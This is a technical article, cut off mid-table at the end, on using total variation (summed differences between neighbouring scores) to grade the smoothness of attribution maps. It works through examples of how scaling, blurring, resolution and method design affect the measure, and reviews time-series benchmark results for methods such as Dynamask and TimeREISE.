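# Smoothness of attribution maps: summing differences between neighbouring features, and whether smoother maps are easier for people to interpret

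## Attribution maps and the sum of differences between neighbours

An attribution map is a set of scores for how much each feature of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. The features can be the pixels of a photograph, the time steps of a recording or the words of a sentence. For images, the map is also called a saliency map and is usually drawn as a heatmap over the picture. One of the simplest ways to grade an attribution map is to add up the absolute differences between neighbouring scores, which gives its total variation. A smooth map, whose scores change little from one feature to the next, has a lower total than a fragmented one, whose high scores are scattered in many separate pieces. Some researchers who use this measure take a low total as a sign that people will find the map easier to interpret.

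*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution for a network F that turns n input numbers into one output between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a photograph shows a dog. The attribution for an input x is a list of n numbers, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gets a map of about 50,000 scores. The i-th number is the contribution of the i-th feature, measured against a baseline input that represents the absence of evidence. For photographs, the baseline is usually a black image.

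*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) includes a photograph of several sheep in which a standard image classifier, ResNet50, detected a cow. The attribution map for "sheep" had high values over the white animals, and the map for "cow" had high values over the one black sheep, perhaps because the training data contained few black sheep. The same photograph and network gave two different maps because each map is computed for one particular output.

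The public dataset ECG5000 contains electrocardiogram recordings of heartbeats, which a classifier sorts into five classes. Each recording has 140 time steps, so its attribution map is a row of 140 scores. In *TimeREISE*, Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed (2022) plotted the maps that six methods gave for one of these recordings. The maps had roughly the same shape, but two methods also marked the first downward peak as important, even though altering that part of the recording barely changed the prediction.

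### Where the scores come from

Seven methods recur in the literature on smoothness. The oldest on images is the plain gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) differentiates the score for a class with respect to every pixel and takes the absolute value of the derivative (on colour images, the largest across the three colour channels). This takes one backward pass through the network. But the gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change, and a feature can matter even when its derivative is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there assigns x an attribution of zero.

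Their remedy is Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the distance travelled. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is ½, the distance is 2, and x gets a score of 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline.

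SmoothGrad, introduced by Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues in *SmoothGrad* (2017), averages the gradient maps of many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues preferred noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range and saw little further change beyond 50 copies. Guided Backpropagation, introduced by Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), alters the backward pass by discarding negative values at each rectifier unit (a unit that outputs max(0, z)), and the resulting maps are very crisp.

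Other methods change the input and don't use the network's internals. Occlusion, introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), covers one patch of the input at a time and records how far the output falls. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides an image into superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), hides random sets of them, and fits a linear model to the network's responses. The linear model's weights are the scores, so all pixels in one superpixel share a score. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that does use gradients, but only back to the last convolutional layer, which holds a small grid of features for the whole image. The method weights this grid by its effect on the class score and stretches it to the size of the image.

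These methods are also used on data other than photographs. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) lists recent heart-signal studies that use LIME, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. A method's design partly determines how smooth its maps are. For example, a map that Grad-CAM has enlarged from a small grid cannot change sharply from pixel to pixel, regardless of the network.

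### Total variation

For a sequence of scores a(1), a(2), …, a(T), the total variation is

TV = Σ |a(t+1) − a(t)|, summed over t = 1, …, T−1.

A recording with several channels has one such sum per channel, and the measure adds these sums without comparing one channel with another. For an image, the measure adds the absolute differences between each pixel and its neighbours to the right and below.

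Electrocardiograms show how dips in an attribution map add to the sum of differences. A hospital recording has several leads, each of which is a channel. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) compares a map over such leads with the time spans that a cardiologist had marked. The overlap was fairly good, with a Dice coefficient of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in two of the leads the scores dropped sharply around 50 milliseconds, in the middle of the stretch that mattered, as the signal passed through zero. Total variation counts such a dip twice, once as the scores fall and once as they recover. Some methods produce these dips by construction. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies by the input value, so a time step where the signal is zero gets a score of zero however much the network relies on it.

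The sum grows with the size of the input. One of the road-surface datasets in *TimeREISE* has 4,201 time steps per recording, about thirty times as many as ECG5000, so its sums would be larger for that reason alone. Most published figures are therefore means. *Time to Focus* (2022), a benchmark of attribution methods for time series, averages the differences within each sample. For images, *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) divides the sum by the number of pixels and calls the result average total variation. This is not quite the mean difference, because an image has nearly twice as many neighbouring pairs as pixels. The sum and the mean always rank two maps of the same input in the same order.

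The total also depends on the scale of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten makes it ten times larger without changing the picture. To deal with this, Goh and colleagues first take absolute values, clip the top one per cent and rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1.

Some authors square the differences instead of taking their absolute values. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) also weights each pair of features by how similar the two are, which extends the idea to data with no natural row or grid. A rise from 0 to 1 adds 1 to a sum of absolute differences, whether it happens in one step or in ten equal steps. In a sum of squared differences, the single step adds 1 and the ten steps together add 0.1. Squaring therefore favours regions with blurred edges over regions with hard ones, which absolute differences do not.

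Because total variation tolerates edges, Rudin, Osher and Fatemi used it in 1992 to remove noise from images without blurring the outlines. In 2005, Tibshirani and colleagues introduced the sum of absolute differences to statistics with the fused lasso, a regression method that pushes neighbouring coefficients towards equal values.

### Other things called smoothness or continuity

The terminology is inconsistent. Mercier and colleagues call total variation along the time axis "Continuity". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of these methods, use "continuity in x" to mean that a small change in the input should produce only a small change in the map. Tadesse and colleagues call smoothness within one map "internal robustness".

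The property Sarpong and Commey have in mind is usually called robustness. One common measure of it, max-sensitivity, is the largest distance between the map of an input x and the map of any input within a small radius of x. Computing it requires maps for at least two inputs, whereas total variation compares entries within a single map.

Smoothness can also have a third meaning, which is how steadily the model's output and its derivatives change as the input moves. Smilkov and colleagues changed an image by an amount no human could see and found that the derivative for a single pixel varied widely along the way. SmoothGrad, named for how it treats these fluctuations, averages each pixel's derivative over noisy copies of the image. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed version of this average is exactly the gradient of a blurred copy of the model. SmoothGrad doesn't average neighbouring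 pixels together, so any reduction in the map's total variation is a by-product.

A smooth function with a robust attribution map can still have high total variation in that map. Suppose a linear model's output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights that alternate between 1 and 0. The function is extremely smooth, and its gradient map is perfectly robust because it is the same list of weights at every input. Yet the map's total variation is as high as it can be for scores between 0 and 1. Conversely, a map can have low total variation and very poor robustness if it shows a soft, compact blob that jumps from one corner of the image to another after an invisible change.

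Sparsity, the last of the related ideas, describes how few features carry most of the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues enforce it in LIME by allowing at most K non-zero weights, and Tadesse and colleagues penalise the sum of the absolute scores. Neither quantity depends on where the features are, so shuffling a map's pixels leaves its sparsity unchanged but usually changes its total variation a great deal.

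### Faithfulness, deletion and insertion

Faithfulness is how accurately a map reflects what the model relies on, which is different from how well the map agrees with human judgement. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road under it. A map that highlights the road is correct about the classifier, but it would score lower when compared with a human-drawn box around the car.

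Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that need no human annotation. In the deletion test, a program removes pixels from the image in order of their scores, highest first, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. If the highest-scored pixels matter most to the prediction, the curve drops quickly, so a small area under it is good. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order to an empty or degraded image, and a large area is good. Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to a constant value rather than blurring them, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred patches from their surroundings. For insertion they start from a blurred image, because a classifier may mistake an oval region uncovered on a blank canvas for a balloon. For time series, Mercier and colleagues start insertion from a recording that holds only mean values, and they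 track accuracy instead of probability.

Sundararajan and colleagues had objected to this family of tests a year before *RISE*. An image with holes in it is unnatural, so the output may fall only because the network has never seen a similar image. They found no empirical test that could separate this effect from a fault in the model or the attribution method.

The tests may also favour certain shapes of map, though it is unclear which. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports, for an image classifier and 1,000 ImageNet pictures, that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion, since a spread-out map brings in useful secondary detail early. Mercier and colleagues claim the reverse for time series, with methods that use a window, such as occlusion, doing better on deletion and spiky gradient maps doing better on insertion. They base this on average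 ranks over 17 datasets, but their average scores do not fit the claim well. Occlusion beat both gradient methods on insertion (0.665, against 0.656 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.599 for Integrated Gradients), and Guided Backpropagation was slightly better than occlusion on deletion.

In one version, Tadesse and colleagues measure faithfulness by the squared distance between the map and the plain gradient. The plain gradient is then perfectly faithful, however ragged it looks, and smoothing it can only make it less so. But under deletion and insertion, a smoothed map can score higher than the plain gradient. Whether smoothing reduces faithfulness therefore depends partly on which measure a study uses.

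### What the measure does not use

Total variation depends only on the attribution map. Computing it doesn't require querying the network, and a program can lower it by blurring the map after the network has finished running. A map with the same score everywhere has a total variation of zero, the lowest possible value. A recent variant in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) also uses the input image, penalising variation in the map mainly where the image has little structure, but it still doesn't use the model.

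The sum of differences also doesn't depend on who is reading the map. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that interpretability does depend on the audience: a machine-learning practitioner may be able to read a small Bayesian network, while a layperson would be more comfortable with a few weighted features. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* notes that explanations of this kind have no ground truth, so there is also no correct map to check against.

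A low sum of differences between neighbouring features does not by itself show that people find a map easier to interpret. That claim needs evidence from readers, such as their ratings, reading times, recall, or ability to predict the model's behaviour after seeing the map. Studies also need to check that the map is faithful to the network, because a blurred map can be pleasant to look at but inaccurate.

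## What the measure rewards and penalises, worked on small maps

Suppose a classifier reads a recording of eight time steps, and an attribution method gives three of the steps a score of 1 and the other five a score of 0. If the three steps are next to each other, as in 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, the score rises once and falls once, so the total variation is 2. If they are spread out, as in 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, the score changes six times and the total variation is 6, although the map is just as sparse.

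The lower total does not make the first map more accurate. If the network relies on three separate moments, the scattered map is the correct one, but the measure still penalises it. Mercier and colleagues acknowledge that low values are better for cognitive load but may conflict with correctness.

Moving the block two steps to the right gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, which also has a total of 2. If the network relies on steps 3 to 5, this map marks only one of them but has the same total as the correct map. Moving the block one step further, to the end of the recording, lowers the total to 1 because the scores no longer return to 0. So a block at the edge gets a better total than the same block in the middle, for a reason unrelated to the network.

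A constant map has a total of 0, the best possible, even though it ranks no step above any other. Uninformative maps can also get the best result on other automatic measures. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a map of all zeros does so on a measure called Complexity. A map of all ones does so on Average Drop, which measures how much confidence a classifier loses when it sees only the highlighted part of an image. One remedy is to combine several measures, since the map of all ones does badly on Complexity.

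A nearly constant map is sometimes the right answer, however. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of aerial and satellite images, includes a picture labelled "forest" in which trees cover almost everything. A sparsity measure gave a better score to a map concentrated on one small area, which the study calls compact but misleading. Total variation gives a better score to an evenly spread map, because the differences between its neighbouring features sum to nearly zero. Researchers use both measures as signs of a simple explanation, but the two measures can rank the same pair of maps in opposite orders.

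### Peaks, slopes and squared differences

The width of a peak does not affect the total. If a map starts at zero, rises to a single peak of height h and falls back to zero, the rise and the fall each add h, so the total is 2h. A spike (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the three-step block and a gentle hump (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, ⅔, ⅓, 0, 0) all have a total of 2.

With several peaks, the total is twice the sum of the peak heights minus twice the sum of the values at the dips between them. For example, 0, 0, 1, ½, 1, 0, 0, 0 has two peaks of 1 and a dip to ½, so its total is 2 × (2 − ½) = 3. The measure therefore penalises extra peaks and deep dips, but not steep sides.

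Squared differences do penalise steep sides. The sum of squares is 2 for the spike and the block, but 6 × 1/9, or about 0.67, for the hump.

*ASAP* (Rong and Bailis, 2017), which describes a system that smooths line charts automatically, uses a third measure, "roughness", defined as the standard deviation of the differences between neighbouring points. A line that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 has a roughness of zero because all its differences are equal, but its total variation is 1. Results about one of these measures therefore may not hold for another.

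### How scaling changes the ranking

Researchers usually rescale attribution maps before comparing them. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), a paper on predicting where people look in a picture, lists three common ways to rescale: by the range of the scores, their standard deviation, or their sum. The choice affects how much a single extreme score matters. The table below gives the total variation of four maps under each scaling.

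| Map | Largest score set to 1 | Scores sum to 1 | Standard deviation set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block: 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 4.1 |
| Spike: 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Scattered: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 2 | 12.4 |
| Scattered with outlier: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 10 | 1.6 | 1.23 | 5.0 |

When the largest score is 1, the spike and the block tie. When the scores sum to 1, each feature in the block scores ⅓, so the block's total falls to ⅔, while the spike's stays at 2. The scattered map ties with the spike, because each of its three peaks has a height of ⅓ and adds ⅔ to the total. Any number of isolated peaks that sum to 1 will have a total of 2, as long as none is at the edge. Under this scaling, the total no longer depends on the number of separate pieces, and the measure mostly rewards spreading the scores over wide areas.

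The last row shows the effect of an outlier. Replacing the final 0 of the scattered map with a 10 raises the unscaled total from 6 to 16. Dividing every score by 10, so that the largest is 1 again, then reduces the total to 1.6. The three original peaks are still separate but only 0.1 high. The map has become more irregular, yet its total is now better than the block's. The clipping step that Goh and colleagues use limits this effect.

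*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) concludes that dividing by the maximum is suitable for displaying a map but not for measuring distances between maps. If scores are random draws from a normal distribution, their maximum keeps growing as the number of draws increases, whereas their average converges. By the same argument, a map with more pixels will tend to have a larger maximum, so dividing by it will shrink the other scores more.

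Recent papers don't all scale maps the same way. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods on two families of image classifier, takes absolute values and then stretches each map so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 1. *Playing the network backward* (2026) divides by the largest absolute value and does not subtract the minimum. The difference matters for maps that are almost flat. Dividing by the largest value leaves the map 0.9, 1, 0.9, 1, 0.9, 1, 0.9, 0.9 unchanged, with a total of 0.6. Stretching turns it into 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, with a total of 6. Stretching a constant map means dividing zero by zero, so the program needs a special rule for that case.

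Taking absolute values can also hide variation. Many methods give positive scores to features that support a prediction and negative scores to features that count against it. The map 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 changes by 2 at each of its seven transitions, so its total is 14. Taking absolute values makes every score 1, which reduces the total to 0. This step never raises the total, and it lowers it whenever two neighbouring scores have opposite signs.

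### Blurring

A simple way to blur the scattered map is to replace each score with the average of itself and its two neighbours, counting steps beyond the ends as zero. This gives ⅓, ⅓, ⅔, ⅓, ⅔, ⅓, ⅓, 0, and the total falls from 6 to 1.67. Part of this drop comes from the lower peaks. Rescaling the map to a maximum of 1 raises the total to 2.5, still less than half of the original.

The same blur turns the block into the gentle hump described above, whose total is still 2. So without rescaling, the blurred scattered map has a better total than the block, whether or not the block is blurred too.

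Blurring adds no information about the model, and it can make a map less accurate. The original scattered map had high scores at steps 2, 4 and 6, but after blurring the highest scores are at steps 3 and 5, which originally scored zero. If the original map was right, a reader of the blurred map will look first at two steps that the network did not use.

Blurring can also correct a map. Suppose the network relies on steps 3 to 5, but a noisy attribution method misses the middle one and produces 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The three-point average is 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅔, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, which peaks at step 4, the middle of the correct stretch. Rong and Bailis note that a moving average is the best way to recover a trend when the fluctuations around it are normally distributed. The total falls from 6 to 1.67 in the earlier example and from 4 to 1.33 in this one, so we can't tell from the drop whether the blur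 removed noise or real detail.

The drop in the total depends on the width of the averaging window. When the window moves one step, one score enters and one leaves, so the average changes by the difference between those two scores divided by the window width w. If the scores are independent random noise, averaging therefore reduces the typical difference between neighbours by a factor of w. It reduces the standard deviation of the scores by a factor of only √w, so if a researcher rescales the averaged scores by their standard deviation, the total falls by a factor of √w overall. After this rescaling, a nine-step window makes pure noise look about three times smoother.

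However, a wider window does not always give a smoother map. The scattered map repeats every two steps, so a two-step average gives ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, ½, 0, with a total of 0.5, compared with 1.67 for the three-step average. Rong and Bailis use this effect to choose windows that match the natural period of a chart, such as a week for taxi journeys.

ASAP also includes a safeguard against smoothing too much. The paper's example is a series with one value of 10 and all others between −1 and 1. Averaging would shrink the 10, which is the value a user most needs to see. ASAP accepts a smoother version only if it preserves the series' kurtosis, a statistic that is high when rare, extreme values account for much of the variance. Total variation has no such safeguard, so its score keeps improving with more smoothing until the map is flat.

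### Images and perimeters

If an image's attribution map contains only zeros and ones, its total variation is the perimeter of the highlighted regions, measured in pixel sides, as long as no region touches the border of the image. Each pixel side along the perimeter separates a highlighted pixel from an unhighlighted neighbour, and each such pair adds 1 to the total.

A block of 3 by 3 pixels has a total of 12, and a straight line of nine pixels has a total of 20. Nine isolated pixels have four exposed sides each, so their total is 36. A diagonal line of nine pixels has the same total as the isolated pixels because its pixels touch only at the corners, even though people see the line as a single object.

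Filling in the steps between the diagonal pixels takes eight extra pixels and leaves the total at 36. A solid square of 9 by 9 pixels has the same total, although it contains 81 pixels. By the one-peak rule from the time series, each row or column that passes through a region once adds 2 to the total, however many pixels it crosses. The staircase and the square both occupy nine rows and nine columns, so both have a total of 2 × 18 = 36.

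The total therefore also depends on the direction of the edges. An upright square 100 pixels wide has a total of 400, which is its perimeter. Turning it by 45 degrees makes it about 141 pixels wide and 141 tall, which raises the total to about 566. *Total Variation Denoising on Hexagonal Grids* (Kirisits, 2012) describes this as a known problem in using total variation to clean up photographs. Edges that follow the grid add less to the total than other edges of the same length.

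One solution is to compare each pixel with its diagonal neighbours as well. Kirisits derives the weight for each pair from a theorem that relates the length of a curve to the number of straight lines that cross it. For eight neighbours on a square grid, the weights are about 0.39 for horizontal and vertical pairs and 0.28 for diagonal pairs. The table applies these weights to the same shapes.

| Shape | Pixels | Four neighbours | Eight neighbours, weighted |
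|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 block | 9 | 12 | 10.3 |
| Straight line | 9 | 20 | 17.9 |
| Diagonal line | 9 | 36 | 19.7 |
| Isolated pixels | 9 | 36 | 24.1 |
| 9 by 9 square | 81 | 36 | 33.0 |

When the measure compares each pixel with its eight neighbours, the diagonal line has nearly the same total as the straight one and a clearly lower total than the isolated pixels. This ranking is closer to what a viewer would see.

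Another common version takes the differences to the right and below at each pixel, squares them, adds them and takes the square root. In theory it is less sensitive to direction, but on a grid the total can still depend on which way a line slopes. The nine-pixel diagonal has a total of 30.7 if it runs down to the right and 26.0 if it runs down to the left.

### Maps with intermediate scores

The perimeter rule extends to maps with intermediate scores. For any threshold, the pixels that score above it form a region with a perimeter. The total variation is the sum of these perimeters, each weighted by the range of thresholds it covers. For example, a 3 by 3 block with a score of 1 might be surrounded by a ring of pixels with a score of ½, making a 5 by 5 patch. For thresholds between 0 and ½, the region is the whole patch, with a perimeter of 20. For thresholds between ½ and 1, it is the inner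 block, with a perimeter of 12. The total variation is ½ × 20 + ½ × 12 = 16.

Mathematicians call this the coarea formula. *The anisotropic total variation and surface area measures* (2022) states it for functions in any number of dimensions, including versions that weight an edge according to its direction. On a pixel grid, the formula holds exactly for sums of absolute differences but, as Kirisits notes, not for the square-root version.

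Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, tested whether maps become more readable after calibration, which adjusts a classifier so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. They split each map into foreground and background at a single threshold, chosen automatically by Otsu's method, and computed the total variation of the result, which is the perimeter of the foreground. This score fell after calibration for the two methods they tested that use only the classifier's outputs, and they concluded that the maps were more readable. That conclusion depends on their assumption that smooth maps tend to highlight structures people recognise.

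Using one threshold also discards most of the map. Otsu's method chooses the threshold that best separates the scores into two groups. For the scattered map with an outlier, it puts the 10 in one group and everything else in the other. The map becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, with a total of 1, and the three smaller peaks disappear.

### Thin structures and small spots

Thin structures score badly because of the perimeter rule. Suppose a classifier detects an eye disease from the blood vessels in a photograph of the retina. A faithful map would highlight long, branching lines, many of them diagonal. A blob covering the whole area would have a much lower total, even though it would include much tissue the classifier did not use.

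For small spots, the result again depends on scaling. In a time series with a maximum score of 1, a spike and a block have the same total. In an image with the same maximum, a single pixel has a total of 4 and a 3 by 3 block has a total of 12, so the pixel counts as smoother. If the scores are instead scaled to sum to 1, the pixel's total stays at 4 and the block's falls to 1.33, so the block counts as smoother.

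The preference for small perimeters caused visible faults when Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, reconstructed photographs from the numbers inside a neural network. They used total variation as a penalty to keep the results natural, but the reconstructions contained isolated bright spikes. Mahendran and Vedaldi explain that total variation penalises a sharp change no more than a gradual one, so the penalty is lowest when the change is concentrated around a small perimeter. Squaring the differences removed the spikes but washed out the edges. A heavy total variation penalty on attribution maps can similarly favour small regions. In *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) obtained a tiny highlighted region when they heavily weighted both total variation and a penalty on area.

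Several small spots have a high total for the area they cover. Ten isolated pixels have a total of 40, the same as a solid 10-by-10 square. Kirisits observed a consequence of this when he removed noise from a standard test image of a head. Slightly stronger smoothing removed the smallest ellipses along with the noise.

### Coarse maps enlarged to image size

Methods such as Grad-CAM have an advantage on this measure because they enlarge a coarse grid of scores to the size of the image. In a time series, for example, repeating every score ten times adds only differences of zero, so the sum of differences stays the same. The map becomes ten times longer, so the mean difference falls by roughly a factor of ten.

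Enlarging an image's map by a factor of k makes every outline k times longer but gives the map k² times as many pixels, so the total per pixel falls by a factor of k. Scafarto and colleagues, for instance, used a version of RISE that hides parts of the image with random 8 by 8 grids, enlarged to full size. The most fragmented map possible on an 8 by 8 grid is a chessboard of zeros and ones. All 112 pairs of neighbours differ, so the total per pixel is 112/64, or 1.75. Enlarging the chessboard 28 times, to 224 by 224 pixels, reduces this to 0.0625.

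A full-size chessboard of single pixels has a total of about 1.99 per pixel, some 32 times that of the enlarged chessboard. A full-size map with 784 stray pixels, less than 2 per cent of the image, has the same total as the enlarged chessboard. Enlarging with linear interpolation, so that each square fades gradually into the next, roughly halves that total. So comparing a coarse method with a pixel-level method largely measures their difference in resolution.

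*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* brings all maps to a common size before scoring. That makes the scores comparable in form but does not remove this advantage, because enlarging a coarse map adds no fine detail. Shrinking the detailed maps would be fairer to them, and Goh and colleagues take a partial step in that direction by scoring at several scales.

### Data with no natural order

Time steps and pixels have natural neighbours, but the columns of a table usually don't. A model that predicts loan defaults might use eight columns, including age, income and postcode, in an arbitrary order. If three columns score 1 and the rest score 0, reordering them can produce any whole-number total from 1 to 6, with an average of 3.75 over all possible orders. Sorting the columns by score always gives the lowest possible total, which is the highest score minus the lowest. Reordering doesn't change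 the model or the explanation, so an ordinary sum of differences is meaningless for such data.

The measure can still work if a researcher specifies which features count as neighbours. *Cross-Temperature Defect Identification in Atomistic Simulations via Multi-Level Domain Alignment* (2026) does this for simulated materials, where the atoms do not sit in neat rows and each has a probability of belonging to a defect. It links neighbouring atoms and gives each link a weight. It then multiplies the absolute difference in probability between each linked pair by the link's weight, sums these products, and divides by the total weight. The result does not depend on the order in which a file lists the atoms.

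For a table, the links could connect columns that carry similar information, as in the similarity weights of Tadesse and colleagues. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) describe a dataset that records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. They argue that the duplication should not change which factors seem important, but that many attribution methods divide the credit between such columns arbitrarily. With a link of weight 1 between the two columns, scores of 0.8 and 0 add 0.8 to the weighted sum, while scores of 0.4 and 0.4 add nothing. If the model uses only the Celsius column, the weighted measure penalises the faithful scores, 0.8 and 0, although the even split may well be easier to understand.

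## Time series classifiers: the score called Continuity

Dominique Mercier is first author of two 2022 studies from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence that report Continuity scores (total variation along the time axis) for a range of attribution methods. The first, *Time to Focus*, is a benchmark, and the second introduces TimeREISE, a method that produces much smoother maps. In the TimeREISE study, Mercier and colleagues argue that noise in a map does more harm on a time series than on a photograph. They say that a reader cannot inspect every point because a recording can have any length and any number of channels, and that large spikes within small windows add ambiguity and cognitive load.

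### Twelve methods on six datasets

*Time to Focus* trained a one-dimensional version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, on each of six datasets. It then used twelve methods to compute maps for 100 test recordings per dataset, without tuning the methods to the data.

Five of the methods use gradients: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Input × Gradient (which multiplies each derivative by the input value) and GradientShap (which averages gradients over random samples). Four methods perturb the input: occlusion, feature ablation (which replaces one value at a time with a baseline), feature permutation (which shuffles values) and Dynamask (which learns a mask over the recording). The study lists LIME, KernelShap and Shapley Value Sampling as "miscellaneous", although they also alter the input, changing random combinations of features.

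The table gives the mean absolute difference between neighbouring time steps, so lower values mean smoother maps. Feature ablation and feature permutation had identical scores, so they share a row. The last column is the average across the six datasets.

| Method | Anomaly | Character-Trajectories | ECG5000 | Face-Detection | FordA | UWave-Gesture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.0282 | 0.0014 | 0.0252 | 0.0107 | 0.0159 | 0.0015 | 0.014 |
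| Occlusion | 0.0623 | 0.0183 | 0.0419 | 0.0367 | 0.0535 | 0.0284 | 0.040 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.0801 | 0.0390 | 0.0508 | 0.0620 | 0.0855 | 0.0537 | 0.062 |
| Feature ablation / permutation | 0.0784 | 0.0395 | 0.0584 | 0.0624 | 0.0815 | 0.0601 | 0.063 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.0773 | 0.0365 | 0.0505 | 0.0583 | 0.0885 | 0.0713 | 0.064 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0864 | 0.0369 | 0.0609 | 0.0632 | 0.0858 | 0.0508 | 0.064 |
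| GradientShap | 0.0947 | 0.0368 | 0.0616 | 0.0613 | 0.0813 | 0.0543 | 0.065 |
| LIME | 0.1122 | 0.0496 | 0.0498 | 0.0010 | 0.0883 | 0.0928 | 0.066 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.1201 | 0.0537 | 0.0913 | 0.0957 | 0.0801 | 0.0526 | 0.082 |
| Plain gradient | 0.1176 | 0.0748 | 0.1439 | 0.1170 | 0.1229 | 0.0842 | 0.110 |
| KernelShap | 0.1423 | 0.1086 | 0.0641 | 0.1671 | 0.1973 | 0.1795 | 0.143 |

Only two perturbation methods, Dynamask and occlusion, give clearly smoother maps than the gradient methods, though the study concludes that perturbation methods do so in general. Feature ablation also perturbs the input, but its average Continuity is almost the same as that of Integrated Gradients. Occlusion probably gives smoother maps than feature ablation because it covers a window of several steps, so neighbouring steps share much of their attribution, whereas feature ablation tests each value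 separately. KernelShap also uses no gradients, yet its maps are the most fragmented of all.

The study also counts LIME among the smoothest methods, but this result depends on one dataset, FaceDetection, where LIME's score was close to zero. On the other five datasets, LIME's average score is 0.079, compared with 0.064 for Integrated Gradients.

Dynamask's maps are smooth partly because its training penalises jumps between neighbouring steps. The training also pushes every score towards 0 or 1, so Dynamask barely ranks the points it selects. The researchers measured the effect of this by starting from a recording of zeros and restoring the original values in order of their scores, until 90 per cent of the network's predictions matched the original ones. On CharacterTrajectories, which records pen movements, this required 55 per cent of the data with Dynamask and 12 per cent with Integrated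 Gradients. On UWaveGesture the figures were 61 and 12 per cent, and on FaceDetection Dynamask required all the data. Dynamask did better than Integrated Gradients on FordA, where it required 50 per cent of the data against 70.

Dynamask's most important points also overlapped little with those of other methods. According to the study, this is because the smoothing selects some less important points to keep the mask continuous.

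### How TimeREISE makes a map

TimeREISE adapts RISE, the image method of Petsiuk and colleagues, to recordings with several channels. It works in five steps:

1. Divide the time axis into coarse slices and give each slice in each channel a random value of 0 (hide) or 1 (keep).
2. Enlarge this coarse pattern to the full length of the recording by interpolation, which gives a mask with gradual transitions.
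3. Multiply the recording by the mask, run the classifier on the result and note the score for the class of interest.
4. Repeat this for many masks, with several slice widths and several proportions of hidden slices.
5. Add up the masks, each weighted by its class score, divide every point by how often the masks kept it, and rescale the map to run from 0 to 1.

A stretch of the recording gets a high attribution if the classifier's score tends to be high when that stretch is visible. RISE hides a fixed proportion of the pixels, but Mercier and colleagues use several proportions so that the user does not have to guess how much of the recording matters. The running time depends on the number of masks, not directly on the length of the recording.

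The maps are smooth because the second step interpolates between coarse values. For example, 1, 0, 1 might become 1, ⅔, ⅓, 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1. If all masks share a grid with points g time steps apart and the interpolation is linear, every mask is a straight line between neighbouring grid points, and so is any weighted sum of masks. The final map is therefore also straight between grid points, apart from the small effect of the division in the last step. Its values lie between 0 and 1, so it can change by at most 1 from one grid point to the next, and the mean difference between neighbouring time steps cannot exceed 1/g.

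If the grid points are ten steps apart, for example, the Continuity score can be at most about 0.1 for any network. Such a map could not show that a network responded only to every second time step. Mixing several slice widths allows more turning points, but no detail finer than the narrowest slices. As with Grad-CAM, the low score therefore results largely from the method's design. Mercier and colleagues also attribute it to the "smooth mask design".

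### Results on 17 datasets

Mercier and colleagues compared TimeREISE with five other methods on 17 datasets, using the InceptionTime network and 100 recordings from each dataset. Besides Continuity, deletion and insertion, they measured sensitivity (a measure of robustness) and infidelity (how badly the map predicts changes in the output under larger perturbations). The table gives the averages. Higher values are better for insertion, and lower values are better for the other four measures.

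| Method | Continuity | Sensitivity | Infidelity | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
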